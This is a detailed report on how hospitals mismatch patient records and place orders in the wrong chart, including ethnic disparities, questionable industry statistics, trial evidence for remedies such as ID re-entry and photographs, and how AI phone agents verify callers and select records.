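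| | 1998–2003 | 2004–2009 | 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| White | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Black | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Chinese or other | 11.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Address outside England | 69.4% | 66.3% | 31.6% |

By 2015, the gaps in missed-match rates between ethnic groups had become small in absolute terms, although the rate for the "Chinese or other" group was still three times the rate for white patients. Patients with addresses outside England, including those from Scotland and Wales, had a much higher rate, and more than half of their records in 2010–2015 had no NHS number. Adding a probabilistic matching step cut their missed matches from 31.6% to 0.8%, so hospitals already had the data to avoid most of these errors.

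Homeless patients' records were also hard to link. The study included 782 patients with no fixed address according to the reference data, but 1,031 according to the exact rules. The rules therefore made homeless patients look less likely to be readmitted than they were.

The ethnic differences were larger in the intensive care study and affected both missed and false matches. Compared with white children, Black children had 3.6 times the odds of a missed match and 4.1 times the odds of a false one. For Asian children the figures were 1.4 and 3.2. The false-match estimates are imprecise because only about 100 children had a false match. Still, if a group has more of both errors, a hospital can't solve the problem by moving the match threshold. It needs better data about those patients, or a method that makes better use of the data it has.

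Missing NHS numbers probably explain part of the English gaps. In 2010–2015, the number was missing from 0.8% of white patients' records, 1.9% of Black patients' and 3.8% of those in the "Chinese or other" group. Unfamiliar names can't explain the gaps directly, because the English rules didn't use names. American software relies heavily on names, so it has problems with them as well as with missing identifiers. A hyphenated surname, or a name that doesn't fit the fields on an English-language form, can easily be entered differently in two records.

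Barboi looked for such differences in Indiana, using 62,000 manually reviewed pairs from four sources:

- 15,000 pairs from the statewide hospital exchange
- 15,000 from newborn screening
- 16,500 that compared the exchange with the Social Security death file
- 15,500 that compared it with a county health department's records

The study reports how accurately a probabilistic algorithm judged record pairs, by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups and from 0.85 to 0.99 across ethnic groups.

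The paper's abstract gives the lowest sensitivity for any racial group as 0.85, but its results section gives 0.58. Both sections give 0.85 as the lowest F1-score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV) for any racial group. With a sensitivity of 0.58, the F1-score could not exceed 0.73 even if every declared match were correct, so 0.58 is probably a mistake, unless the F1-scores are wrong too.

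Much of the variation in accuracy came from the type of record. Newborn screening and the death file had the lowest accuracy, and the newborn results were worse than the hospital exchange's for white, Black and Asian babies. When staff collect the screening data, a newborn's record is only days old and has few details that distinguish one baby from another. The baby may not have a first name yet, and the address and phone number are usually the mother's.

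The death file has no field for sex, but its problems with birth dates matter much more. The two records disagreed on age in about 3,900 of the 16,500 death-file pairs, compared with 33 of the 15,000 pairs from the hospital exchange. Some of the pairs that disagreed were records of different people, but Barboi attributes the differences in accuracy by age mainly to the way each source records birth dates. If a hospital fails to match a death, it goes on treating the patient as alive.

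The study may understate racial differences. It could assign a pair of records to a racial group only if both gave the same race, and race was often blank or inconsistent. This often excluded the patients with the worst data, and accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting details. There were also too few Native American and Pacific Islander patients to analyze separately.

The same pattern appears outside hospitals. When the UK's Office for National Statistics linked the 2021 census to NHS numbers, it estimated that 99.95% of its links were correct. But it found that people in their twenties, men and people from ethnic minorities were underrepresented among the people it had linked.

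### The figures everyone repeats

Articles about patient matching often quote much more dramatic numbers than these. Most of those numbers come from surveys of managers, and it is easy to lose track of their source.

The estimate that 8% to 12% of an average organisation's records are duplicates is usually credited to unnamed industry experts and a RAND Corporation report, which gave an average of 8%, and 15% to 16% for large systems. Barboi gives a range of 5% to 10% and cites a 2009 survey of healthcare organisations in Minnesota's Twin Cities.

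The share of records that are duplicates depends heavily on the hospital. *Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (McCoy, Wright and Kahn, 2013) found that duplicates were common at five academic medical centers but that the rate varied widely between them. HFMA's *Hidden Costs of Duplicate Patient Records* (2018) reports that duplicates made up 22% of all records at one hospital. A study of 12 hospitals in one US system in 2022–2023 found duplicate charts for 1,698 of 73,275 eligible patients, or about 2.3%. So a rate of 8% to 12% is plausible for some hospitals, but it isn't a national measurement.

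In February 2026 BMJ Group, which publishes the journal where the 12-hospital study appeared, announced that patients with duplicate records were five times more likely to die in hospital. In the matched comparison, 11% of them died, against 2.5% of patients with a single record. The duplicates may have caused some of the harm by hiding allergies or past illnesses, but very sick patients are also more likely to get a duplicate chart. Executives told the Pew Charitable Trusts that emergency departments create more duplicates because staff struggle to get accurate details from people who need urgent care. The researchers matched patients on similar characteristics, but they could not account for the number of diagnoses each patient had, and they did not claim to show cause and effect.

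Another common claim is that duplicate records cost $1,950 per inpatient stay. Barboi cites Grannis and colleagues for it, and they cite a press release, Black Book's *Improving Provider Interoperability Congruently Increasing Patient Record Error Rates*. The release describes a "crowdsourced poll" of 1,392 health technology managers in 2017 and 2018. It doesn't explain how respondents estimated the cost of repeated care, or whether the average covers every inpatient or only those with duplicates. The claim that a third of denied insurance claims result from inaccurate patient identification also comes from respondents' estimates in this poll.

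A later post, Black Book's *Improving the Patient Identification Process and Interoperability*, says costs have nearly doubled since 2018. The emergency department figure did rise, from just over $800 a visit to just over $1,700, but the inpatient figure is still exactly $1,950. Grannis and colleagues cite an analysis at Children's Medical Center Dallas that found much smaller costs, averaging nearly $100 per duplicate and more than $1,100 when the duplicate led to repeated tests or delayed treatment. The $1,950 is best treated as an opinion, whereas the Dallas figures at least come from one hospital's own records.

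The third figure comes from a 2019 survey, in which 38% of US healthcare providers reported an adverse event in the previous two years because of a matching problem. NextGate, a patient-matching software company that later merged with Rhapsody, commissioned the survey, and Rhapsody reissued it in *The state of patient matching in America* (2023). The survey had 118 usable responses, 75 of them from providers, and the report calls it a "non-scientific snapshot". If 38% of the 75 said yes, that is about 28 organisations.

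The 38% is a share of organisations, not of patients or errors, so a large hospital system with one such event in two years would count the same as one with a hundred. *Beyond Patient Matching* (Graham, 2026) attributes the figure to "a recent survey", although the responses were collected seven years earlier.

The last of these claims is that hospitals fail to match as many as half of the records they exchange. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Hospital and Clinic Executives See Rising Demand for Accurate Exchange* (2019) says that match rates between organisations could be as low as 50% or 60%. The brief draws on interviews with 18 organisations, and nearly all the interviewees had trouble giving their own organisation's match rate. They knew how many records they had linked but not how many they should have.

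A match rate is a poor measure of matching software without an estimate of how many patients the hospitals share. Care Everywhere found a UCLA record for only 12.6% of the Cedars-Sinai patients it looked up, but those matches included about 83% of the patients the two hospitals shared.

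## How often do clinicians act on the wrong record, and what reduces it?

Even when records are matched accurately, a clinician can open the wrong patient's chart. Staff rarely report these errors when they catch them, so the best figures come from the EHR, which logs who placed and cancelled each order and when.

### The retract-and-reorder measure

Suppose a doctor means to order a chest X-ray for Mr Ali but has Mr Brown's chart open. Two minutes after signing, the doctor notices, cancels the order and places it for Mr Ali. Researchers call this a retract-and-reorder event, in which a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes and then places it for a different patient within the next 10.

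Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. A clinician who cancels an order that quickly has probably made a mistake, and the change in the new order shows what it was. If only the dose changed, the first dose was wrong, and if only the patient changed, the first order was for the wrong patient. A hospital can search years of stored orders for this pattern without anyone having to report errors.

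Clinicians also cancel orders for reasons other than error, so the researchers had to check how often the pattern meant a mistake. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran the search at Montefiore Medical Center in New York between May and August 2010 and phoned the clinicians soon after each event. They confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, a PPV of 76.2%. Many of the false alarms came from specialist rounds, such as those for intravenous feeding, where clinicians often cancel orders quickly for other reasons. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, mention a second check, in an emergency department, that confirmed 66.7% of events, though the sample was small and the confidence interval runs from 54.7% to 78.5%.

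### How often clinicians order for the wrong patient

Adelman and colleagues used this measure to estimate that clinicians at four Montefiore hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, the figure mentioned earlier. Columbia University's *Our Impact* puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders, or about one in 1,700. Because clinicians place so many orders, one clinician in six ordered something for the wrong patient over the year, and one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else.

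Spector and colleagues later found a similar rate at another large New York health system, with 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders in 2018, or 54 per 100,000. These were only 3% of the orders that clinicians cancelled within half an hour. Far more often, the clinician kept the same patient and changed something else, such as the dose.

In the same data, the rate was about 106 per 100,000 for medication orders and 36 per 100,000 for all other orders. Clinicians may be more careless with drugs, or they may be quicker to notice a wrong drug order than a wrong blood test. The measure can't distinguish these explanations because it counts only the errors that clinicians corrected.

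Rates also differ by setting:

| Setting | Events | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Montefiore hospitals, 2009 | 58 | orders |
| Emergency departments, several studies | 142–202 | orders |
| One intensive care study | 27.8 | orders |
| Montefiore outpatient clinics, 2015–2017 | about 8 | order sessions |
| Montefiore inpatient wards, 2015–2017 | about 185 | order sessions |

An order session is a run of orders that one clinician places for one patient. Rates per session are usually higher than rates per order, because one session can contain several orders. In one Boston emergency department, the same errors came to 186 per 100,000 orders and 474 per 100,000 sessions. Anyone using these figures as a human baseline for AI agents has to check which unit a study used.

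Nearly all of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Garrod and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on automated searches for wrong-patient orders. All of the papers were American, and one author had worked on a third of them.

### What the measure misses

The largest gap is errors that nobody noticed. If the doctor in the example never notices the mistake, Mr Brown has an unnecessary X-ray and the search does not find the error.

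The search also misses some errors that people did notice. It counts an order only if the clinician who placed it cancels it within 10 minutes, so it leaves out errors that a pharmacist cancels or that the clinician notices later. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, the median time before someone voided a mistaken medication order was about 23 minutes. That study covered all kinds of medication error, and clinicians may spot a wrong patient sooner than a wrong dose, but the 10-minute limit probably excludes many real errors. The search also covers only orders, so it misses cases where a doctor reads the wrong chart or files a note in it. Spector and colleagues leave out computer-generated orders, which could exclude an agent's orders too.

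A fall in the rate is harder to interpret because clinicians may have made fewer errors or just noticed fewer of them. Researchers who test a remedy have to assume that it doesn't make clinicians less likely to catch their own mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph on the screen, but less obviously so for a prompt that people learn to click through.

### How many errors reach the patient

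Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to count the errors that nobody caught in time. They chose scans that use radiation because New York has a state system where hospitals report radiation given to the wrong patient. They took every order for these scans in a large health system in 2019 and added the state reports to the retract-and-reorder events.

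Of 293,039 orders, 151 were for the wrong patient, or 51.5 per 100,000. Clinicians caught 148 of these errors within minutes, but in the other three cases (about 2%), the hospital scanned the wrong person.

With only three cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. If the Montefiore check applies here, about a quarter of the 148 near misses may have been false alarms, which would raise the share that reached patients to about 2.6%. Errors that a radiographer caught before the scan are in neither count, and adding them would lower the share. The state reports also omit cases in which nobody realised that the wrong person had been scanned.

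The 2% is still a far better estimate than the 24.4% Kim and colleagues found in voluntary reports, which omit most errors that clinicians fix themselves.

The 2% figure may not apply to other orders. An imaging patient has to travel to a scanner and meet a radiographer who asks for a name, whereas a nurse may give a tablet within minutes of the order. If 2% did hold for all orders, around 100 of the 5,246 wrong-patient orders at Montefiore would have reached a patient that year.

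### Why clinicians end up in the wrong chart

Based on the Montefiore phone calls, Spector and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the errors to interruptions and only 10.6% to choosing an adjacent name. In the early days of electronic ordering, researchers relying on surveys and focus groups had concluded that clinicians mostly clicked on the wrong line of a patient list.

Typically, a nurse asks a doctor about a second patient, and the doctor opens that patient's chart to answer, then places the first patient's order in it. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, collected similar accounts. One physician searched for a patient, clicked on the name and later realised "I had mistakenly remained on the previous patient's record". Another blamed windows that don't close automatically.

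The interviews have some weaknesses. The researchers could talk only to people who had caught their own error, and an interruption is a more comfortable explanation than carelessness. But other studies in the review by Garrod and colleagues also found that interruptions were a major cause. One clinician complained that nurses and other doctors assume that someone sitting at a computer is free to answer questions. Clinicians also blamed slow software and long sequences of clicks, which lead people to click without reading. Several thought tiredness was a cause, but the one study that tested this did not find that it was.

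Similar names still matter. Garrod and colleagues report a higher risk when two patients have similar surnames or ages, lie in nearby beds or are under the same medical service. This fits with the interviews if interruptions lead clinicians into the wrong chart and similarity keeps them from noticing. A doctor treating a 30-year-old woman will probably notice an 80-year-old man's name at the top of the screen, but may not notice the name of a 31-year-old woman with nearly the same surname.

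### Why they usually notice

Only a few studies have looked at how people catch these errors. In one, doctors said they usually noticed the mistake when they reviewed the order after signing it. Nurses caught some because the order didn't fit the patient's condition or because a task they expected was missing from their list. Pharmacists caught fewer.

These people all know something about the patient that doesn't come from the open chart. The doctor remembers who needed the drug, and the nurse knows that the man in bed four doesn't have diabetes. Without such knowledge, people in the English ambulance case missed the error for a long time because most of the paperwork repeated the same wrong details.

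These checks are weaker when people are in a hurry or don't know the patient. Clinicians told interviewers that short staffing left them looking after unfamiliar patients, and one admitted relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in rushed orders. But a pharmacist has little reason to suspect that a normal dose of a common drug was ordered for the wrong patient.

### Making clinicians confirm the patient

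Adelman and colleagues tested two ways of making clinicians check the patient's identity before placing orders, in a randomised trial at the four Montefiore hospitals between December 2010 and June 2011. It covered 4,028 clinicians, who placed orders in 901,776 sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm. A second group had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. A third group worked as usual.

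The alert cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the patient's details cut them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because these events are rare, their rate fell by about the same percentages. Typing probably worked better because people can click on an alert without reading it, but they have to look up or remember a patient's initials and age to type them. If the wrong chart is open and they type the details of the patient they have in mind, the software can reject the entry.

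The true effects may be larger. About a quarter of the events in the Montefiore check were false alarms, which neither remedy should affect. If the number of false alarms stayed constant while the total fell by 40%, real errors fell by roughly half.

Two studies in emergency departments found similar effects. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which re-entering patient details cut near misses by 35%. Clinicians said the prompt made them more careful, and that they sometimes spotted the wrong patient before the prompt appeared. In the other study, a new window in the software of five New York emergency departments showed the patient's full name, birth date and medical record number. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, clinicians could not close the window for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%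 in the short term. Both studies compared the same departments before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Re-entering the details takes time. It added 6.6 seconds to each session in the 2013 trial. It added 6.2 seconds in the emergency department project, although people who were used to it took 4.0. By a rough calculation, if Montefiore's nine million orders a year came in sessions of the same size as in the trial, clinicians there would spend about 4,600 extra hours a year typing and would avoid about 2,100 wrong-patient orders, which is a little over two hours of typing for each error avoided. But clinicians already catch most of these errors. If one in 50 would have reached a patient, preventing each of those would take about 110 hours of typing.

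Whether the extra typing is worthwhile depends on the order. Two hours seems too long to spend preventing a mistaken blood count that the doctor would have cancelled anyway, but 110 hours is worthwhile if it prevents a fatal dose. A hospital could ask for the details only before high-risk orders, but none of these studies tested that.

### One open record or four

Because interruptions make people switch between charts, many experts thought hospitals should let clinicians open only one chart at a time. The 2016 edition of the federal guidance on patient identification recommended this, although the evidence was mostly expert opinion and interviews.

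William Southern, Jason Adelman and colleagues then tested it in a randomised trial of the Epic records software at Montefiore. Montefiore Einstein's *Reducing Error in Electronic Health Records* (2019) summarises the trial. From October 2015 to April 2017, 1,669 clinicians could open only one record at a time and 1,687 could open up to four. They placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions. The table gives the number of sessions per 100,000 that included a wrong-patient order.

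| Setting | One record | Up to four | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sessions in the four-record group with only one open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) | 66.2% |
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70–1.28) | 83.4% |

The limit made no significant difference anywhere. This result needs some caution because clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open (last column), so the two groups worked in much the same way. The emergency departments are the best test because clinicians there had several records open in about two-thirds of sessions. The two groups' error rates there were almost identical, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 17%.

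Limiting doctors to one open chart doesn't help, even though interruptions cause most of the errors. An interrupted doctor still has to switch charts to answer a question about another patient, and can then forget that the other patient's chart is still open.

However, in the observational study *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) found slightly more wrong-patient orders when emergency clinicians had more workspaces open. They caution that the link may not be causal, because clinicians open more workspaces when they are busy, and busy clinicians probably make more mistakes anyway.

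Weatherford and colleagues, who revised the guidance, cite reports that clinicians got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. Placing orders under another person's name makes it harder to find out who made a mistake.

### Photographs

A patient's photograph at the top of the chart can help clinicians notice that they have the wrong record open, without interrupting them. Salmasian and colleagues studied this in a Boston emergency department, where registration staff began a campaign in July 2018 to photograph patients as they arrived. Over the two-year study, clinicians placed 2.56 million orders, 23% of them with a photograph on the screen. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 per 100,000 without.

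That is a difference of 28%, which grew to 43% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and other factors. Clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with very ill patients, who were also less likely to have a photograph, so the raw comparison understated the benefit of photographs. The effect was 23% when the researchers included orders from the whole hospital.

The patients photographed were not chosen at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the result. The trend over time is also puzzling. After the campaign began, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about two percentage points a month. If photographs prevented as many errors as the comparison suggests, this should have cut the overall rate by about 14 per 100,000 over a year, but the published decline, though statistically significant, is only about two. Either photographs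 did less than the comparison suggests or the paper has the wrong units for the trend.

*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect at three children's hospitals in Atlanta. Among 3.4 million order sessions, the adjusted odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower when the chart had a photograph. The hospitals' overall rate fell from 31.9 per 100,000 sessions before the photograph programme to 24.3 after they introduced it everywhere. Their starting rate was much lower than in other studies, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

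Photographs were often missing where they might have helped most. Sessions in intensive care had about twice the odds of a wrong-patient event, but children there had less than half the odds of having a photograph. Black and Hispanic children were also less likely to have one. Rzewnicki and colleagues suggest that staff may find it easier to take photographs in outpatient clinics, which would leave out children who mostly come to hospital as emergencies.

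Patient photographs are cheap. The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and expected to spend about $1,000 a year on maintenance and replacements. The photographs also take no time from the clinician placing the order. The evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for re-entering patient details, but they are much less of a burden.

### Distinct names for newborns

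Newborns are especially easy to mix up because hospitals often give them temporary names, so a ward might have a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones at the same time. A seven-year study of children's wards found 117.2 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 orders in newborn intensive care before any remedy was introduced, compared with 74.9 in other children's units, according to Medical Xpress' *More wrong-patient orders in NICU versus non-NICU ped units* (2017).

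One remedy is to put the mother's first name into the baby's, so that Babygirl Jackson becomes Wendysgirl Jackson. After Adelman's team introduced this in a 50-bed newborn intensive care unit, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 36% lower than before, according to Columbia University. Epic made this naming system its standard, and the Joint Commission has required US hospitals to use distinct names for newborns since January 2019.

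PSNet's *Evaluating Serial Strategies for Preventing Wrong-Patient Orders in the NICU* reports that wrong-patient errors in newborn intensive care fell by 61.1% in a seven-year study that combined distinct names with re-entering patient details. That would bring the rate to about 46 per 100,000, well below the starting rate in the other children's units. The study had no randomised comparison, and other changes in the hospital over those seven years may have contributed, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

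The new names help much less with twins. Wendy's twin daughters would be 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl, with the same surname and usually the same birth date. Among 10,819 infants in six New York newborn intensive care units that already used distinct names, there were 66.0 events per 100,000 orders for twins, triplets and larger sets, compared with 41.7 for single babies.

Nearly all of the extra risk came from mix-ups between siblings. Clinicians confused twins and triplets with unrelated babies about as often as they confused single babies with each other (36.1 and 41.7 per 100,000). Mix-ups between siblings added another 29.9. A wrong-patient order affected one in seven sets of twins and one in three sets of three or more.

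Adelman, who led the study, told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that newborns "lack distinguishing physical characteristics", so photographs are unlikely to help much. The Atlanta hospitals didn't take them for babies under six months. Re-entering initials, sex and age would not distinguish same-sex twins either, unless the software also asked for the number at the start of the name.

### Barcodes and biometrics at the bedside

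Most of these remedies apply when someone places an order. Barcodes are used later, when a nurse gives a drug or takes blood. The nurse scans a code on the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the order is for that patient.

Much of the evidence concerns blood samples. In an error called "wrong blood in tube", the blood comes from a different patient than the one on the label, which can lead a hospital to give someone the wrong type of blood. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which this error was less than a third as common at facilities that used electronic identification as at those that relied on manual checks. The facilities that used electronic identification may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

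Some staff also bypass the check by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software accepts the scan, but it doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Scanners also break down. Hospitals therefore have to monitor how staff use the scanners after installing them.

Barcode scanning doesn't catch errors made when a drug is ordered. If a doctor orders Mr Ali's antibiotic in Mr Brown's chart, the nurse goes to Mr Brown and scans his wristband, and the software confirms that the antibiotic is for Mr Brown. So a hospital with excellent scanning can have as many wrong-patient orders as a hospital that doesn't scan.

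Biometrics, such as fingerprints, faces and the pattern of veins in the palm, avoid the problem of spare wristbands because staff can scan them only when the patient is there. Harris Health in Texas asks patients to scan their palms at registration, and Northwell Health in New York uses facial recognition at check-in. Some medication carts can require a palm scan before they release a drug. But privacy laws restrict the use of biometric data in some places, and facial recognition may be less accurate for Black patients. If a matching system already makes more errors for some ethnic groups, adding facial recognition as a second check could repeat the same weakness.

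### The revised SAFER guide

The US government collects advice on these problems in the SAFER guides, a set of checklists that hospitals use to assess their own records software. Weatherford and colleagues revised the guide on patient identification. They searched for research published after 2016, found 896 papers and kept 148. They then graded each recommendation as "required" if the law mandates it, "strong" if studies show that it improves safety, and "medium" if it rests on common sense, expert opinion or reports of what goes wrong without it.

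The new edition, which ONC published in 2025, has 14 recommended practices. Those with a strong grade include:

- showing the information that identifies a patient on every part of the screen
- making names on adjacent lines of a patient list look different from each other
- displaying patients' photographs in several places in the EHR
- scanning wristbands at key points of hospital care
- monitoring for identification errors, for which the guide names the retract-and-reorder measure as a core tool

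The newer edition adds biometrics, graded medium. Warnings when a search returns patients with similar names are also graded medium, but the older edition already recommended them. Another medium-grade practice is the check digit, an extra digit in the medical record number. Software calculates it from the other digits and can use it to reject most mistyped numbers.

The guide no longer tells hospitals to limit clinicians to one open record. Weatherford and colleagues removed that advice because the 2019 trial and several observational studies had found no benefit, and because clinicians worked around the limit. Those are good reasons to drop it, but the trial showed only that the limit didn't reduce the errors clinicians caught, not that having many records open is harmless.

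It is harder to see why the guide puts so little emphasis on re-entering patient details, the remedy with the best trial evidence. Columbia University says the guide recommends entering a patient's initials before signing an order, but this isn't one of the 14 headline practices. Photographs have a strong grade based on two large observational studies and a simulation. The researchers may have given more weight to what clinicians will tolerate, since photographs take none of their time and each extra prompt makes them pay less attention to the other prompts.

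Hospitals don't have to follow most of this advice. Since 2022, those in a Medicare programme that rewards the use of electronic records have had to assess themselves against the SAFER guides every year. For 2026, Medicare requires them to attest "Yes" on this measure, according to Coronis Health, a medical billing company. But hospitals rate how much of the guidance they have implemented on a scale that starts at "Not Implemented (0%)", so a hospital could complete the assessment every year without displaying any patient photographs.

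## How does an AI agent work out which patient it is dealing with?

Doctors usually know which patient they mean before they open a chart, which helps them notice when the chart is wrong. An AI agent may have only a voice on the phone, a row in a list or an instruction such as "repeat the potassium on Mrs Garcia", and it has to turn that into the identifier of one record.

### Agents in use by late 2026

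Most of the agents that hospitals have described publicly handle phone calls and administrative work. Amazon Connect Health, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has unusually detailed public documentation. At the product's launch in March, caller verification was generally available and appointment scheduling was in preview, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026). Pennic (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that scheduling, prescription refills and patient-portal password resets became generally available in November.

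The figures on the use of AWS's patient-verification software come from AWS and its customers. In *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, Kayser (2026) quotes a manager at Temple Health in Philadelphia as saying the software had verified patients on thousands of calls a week since June. AWS told Kayser that the software saves UC San Diego Health about a minute per call and 630 staff hours a week, which implies about 37,800 calls a week, or nearly two million a year.

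Other hospitals use phone agents for more sensitive calls. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

Epic is building agents into its records software: Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians and Penny for billing staff. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that since October these agents, and any that hospitals build with Epic's tools, have also been able to work inside other companies' applications. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes plans to let outside agents connect to Epic's software. Each of these connections needs a reliable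 way to translate one system's patient identifiers into another's.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations had agents in production and another 44% said they were piloting or testing them. Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems, commissioned the survey. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, points out that the survey report doesn't give a response rate or explain how it recruited people, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

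### The caller and the chart

A phone agent has to confirm that the caller is who they say they are and that it has found the right chart. When an adult calls about their own care, the same few answers seem to confirm both, so the two checks are easy to treat as one.

Checking who is calling and finding the right chart can each fail without the other. If a woman truthfully gives her own details and the software opens her twin sister's chart, that is a wrong-patient error. If her ex-husband gives her birth date and ZIP code and cancels her appointment, that is impersonation, not a wrong-patient error, because the software opened the right chart. Asking callers for a passport would stop the ex-husband, but it wouldn't prevent the twin mix-up if the software then linked a genuine passport to the wrong record.

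Most phone checks test what the caller knows. Relatives and former partners often know a patient's birth date and ZIP code, and anyone who has bought stolen data may know them too. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*, the product blocks attempts at "verification bypass". That may stop a caller who tries to persuade the agent to skip its questions, but not a caller who can answer them correctly.

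### Booking an appointment by phone

AWS described the stages of a call in AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* and in later documentation. They run roughly as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, and a language model works out what the caller wants.
2. The agent asks for identifying details.
3. The software looks for a record that fits them.
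4. The agent finds a doctor from the patient's care team, checks the insurance, asks which days suit the caller and offers open slots.
5. It books the chosen slot and sends a confirmation.

AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust* compares the design to a decision tree, in which the agent must meet certain conditions before moving to the next stage. This should make it hard for a caller to book before passing the identity check, but the check's reliability still depends on the details it uses.

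A hospital picks at least three of five identifiers for the agent to check: phone number, birth date, ZIP code, medical record number (MRN) and the last four digits of the social security number. According to AWS's *Agent customization*, the caller first gives a phone number or MRN, then a birth date, then a ZIP code or the social security digits.

Leaving the patient's name off the list may be sensible, because surnames are hard to recognise over the phone. Spelling them out doesn't always help, since B, D and P sound alike. Numbers are easier to recognise, although "thirteenth" and "thirtieth" are often confused. If the system requires an exact match, a misheard digit will usually match no record, which wastes time but does no other harm. After three failed attempts, the agent passes the call to a person. Mishearing is more dangerous in a system that searches by name and accepts near matches,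 because a search for "Marta" may bring up a different patient called Maria.

Names cause trouble even when the software hears them correctly. Suppose a large health system has 1,000 patients called Maria Garcia, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. They make 499,500 pairs, and there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, so around 17 pairs would share a birth date. Placeholder birth dates such as 1 January would add more. An agent that checks only name and birth date can't tell the two women in such a pair apart.

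Phone number, birth date and ZIP code would separate nearly all the Maria Garcias, but not family members. The twins in the earlier matching example, who shared a phone number, would give three identical answers if they also shared a ZIP code. Asking for their first names or the last four digits of their social security numbers would almost always tell them apart.

### Choosing among several records

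AWS's *Epic EHR integration* lists the functions that a hospital has to switch on, including FHIR's match operation and an older patient lookup. The match operation can return several candidates with a score for each. In the earlier example, an agent that simply picked the candidate with the highest score would have chosen the wrong twin.

An agent on the phone has an advantage over ordinary matching software because it can ask another question. But asking "Are you Maria at 12 Oak Street?" could reveal Maria's address to a stranger, and the caller may say yes automatically, a problem ECRI warns nurses about.

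A search that returns only one record can also mislead, as it did in the English ambulance case. An old surname or a mistyped birth date may keep the patient's own record out of the results, and the one record that does appear then looks like a more certain match than it is.

The functions that AWS lists for Epic don't include one for creating a patient record. An agent limited to those functions can't create a duplicate chart for a caller when the search fails, but the person who takes over the call still can.

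Callers may catch some errors themselves, because they know things that didn't come from the chart. If the agent offers an appointment with "your cardiologist, Dr Williams" to someone who has never seen a cardiologist, the caller will probably object. Callers are less likely to notice the error when the wrong chart belongs to a relative who sees the same family doctor.

### When the caller is not the patient

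Designers of phone agents have to allow for people who call on someone else's behalf. Salesforce's *Identity Verification*, a guide for software developers, lists four kinds of caller: the patient, a minor's parent or guardian, an authorised representative and a healthcare provider. AWS also says its verification is for patients and caregivers.

Suppose a mother calls to book her daughter's check-up, and the agent asks, "What is your date of birth?" If she gives her own, and both charts list her mobile number and ZIP code, all three details match her own chart. The agent then books a child's check-up for a 38-year-old woman unless a scheduling rule prevents it. If she gives her daughter's birth date, the agent finds the right chart but may mistake her for the daughter. If the daughter is 16, the agent could then reveal something in the chart that her mother has no right to know.

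A safer agent would first ask who the appointment is for, then keep track of the speaker and the patient separately. It would also need to notice when the patient changes. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*, callers "verify once" and can then complete several tasks. A mother who has booked her daughter's check-up may then ask to refill her own prescription. If the agent stays in the daughter's chart, it makes the same mistake as a doctor who is interrupted and then orders in the wrong chart.

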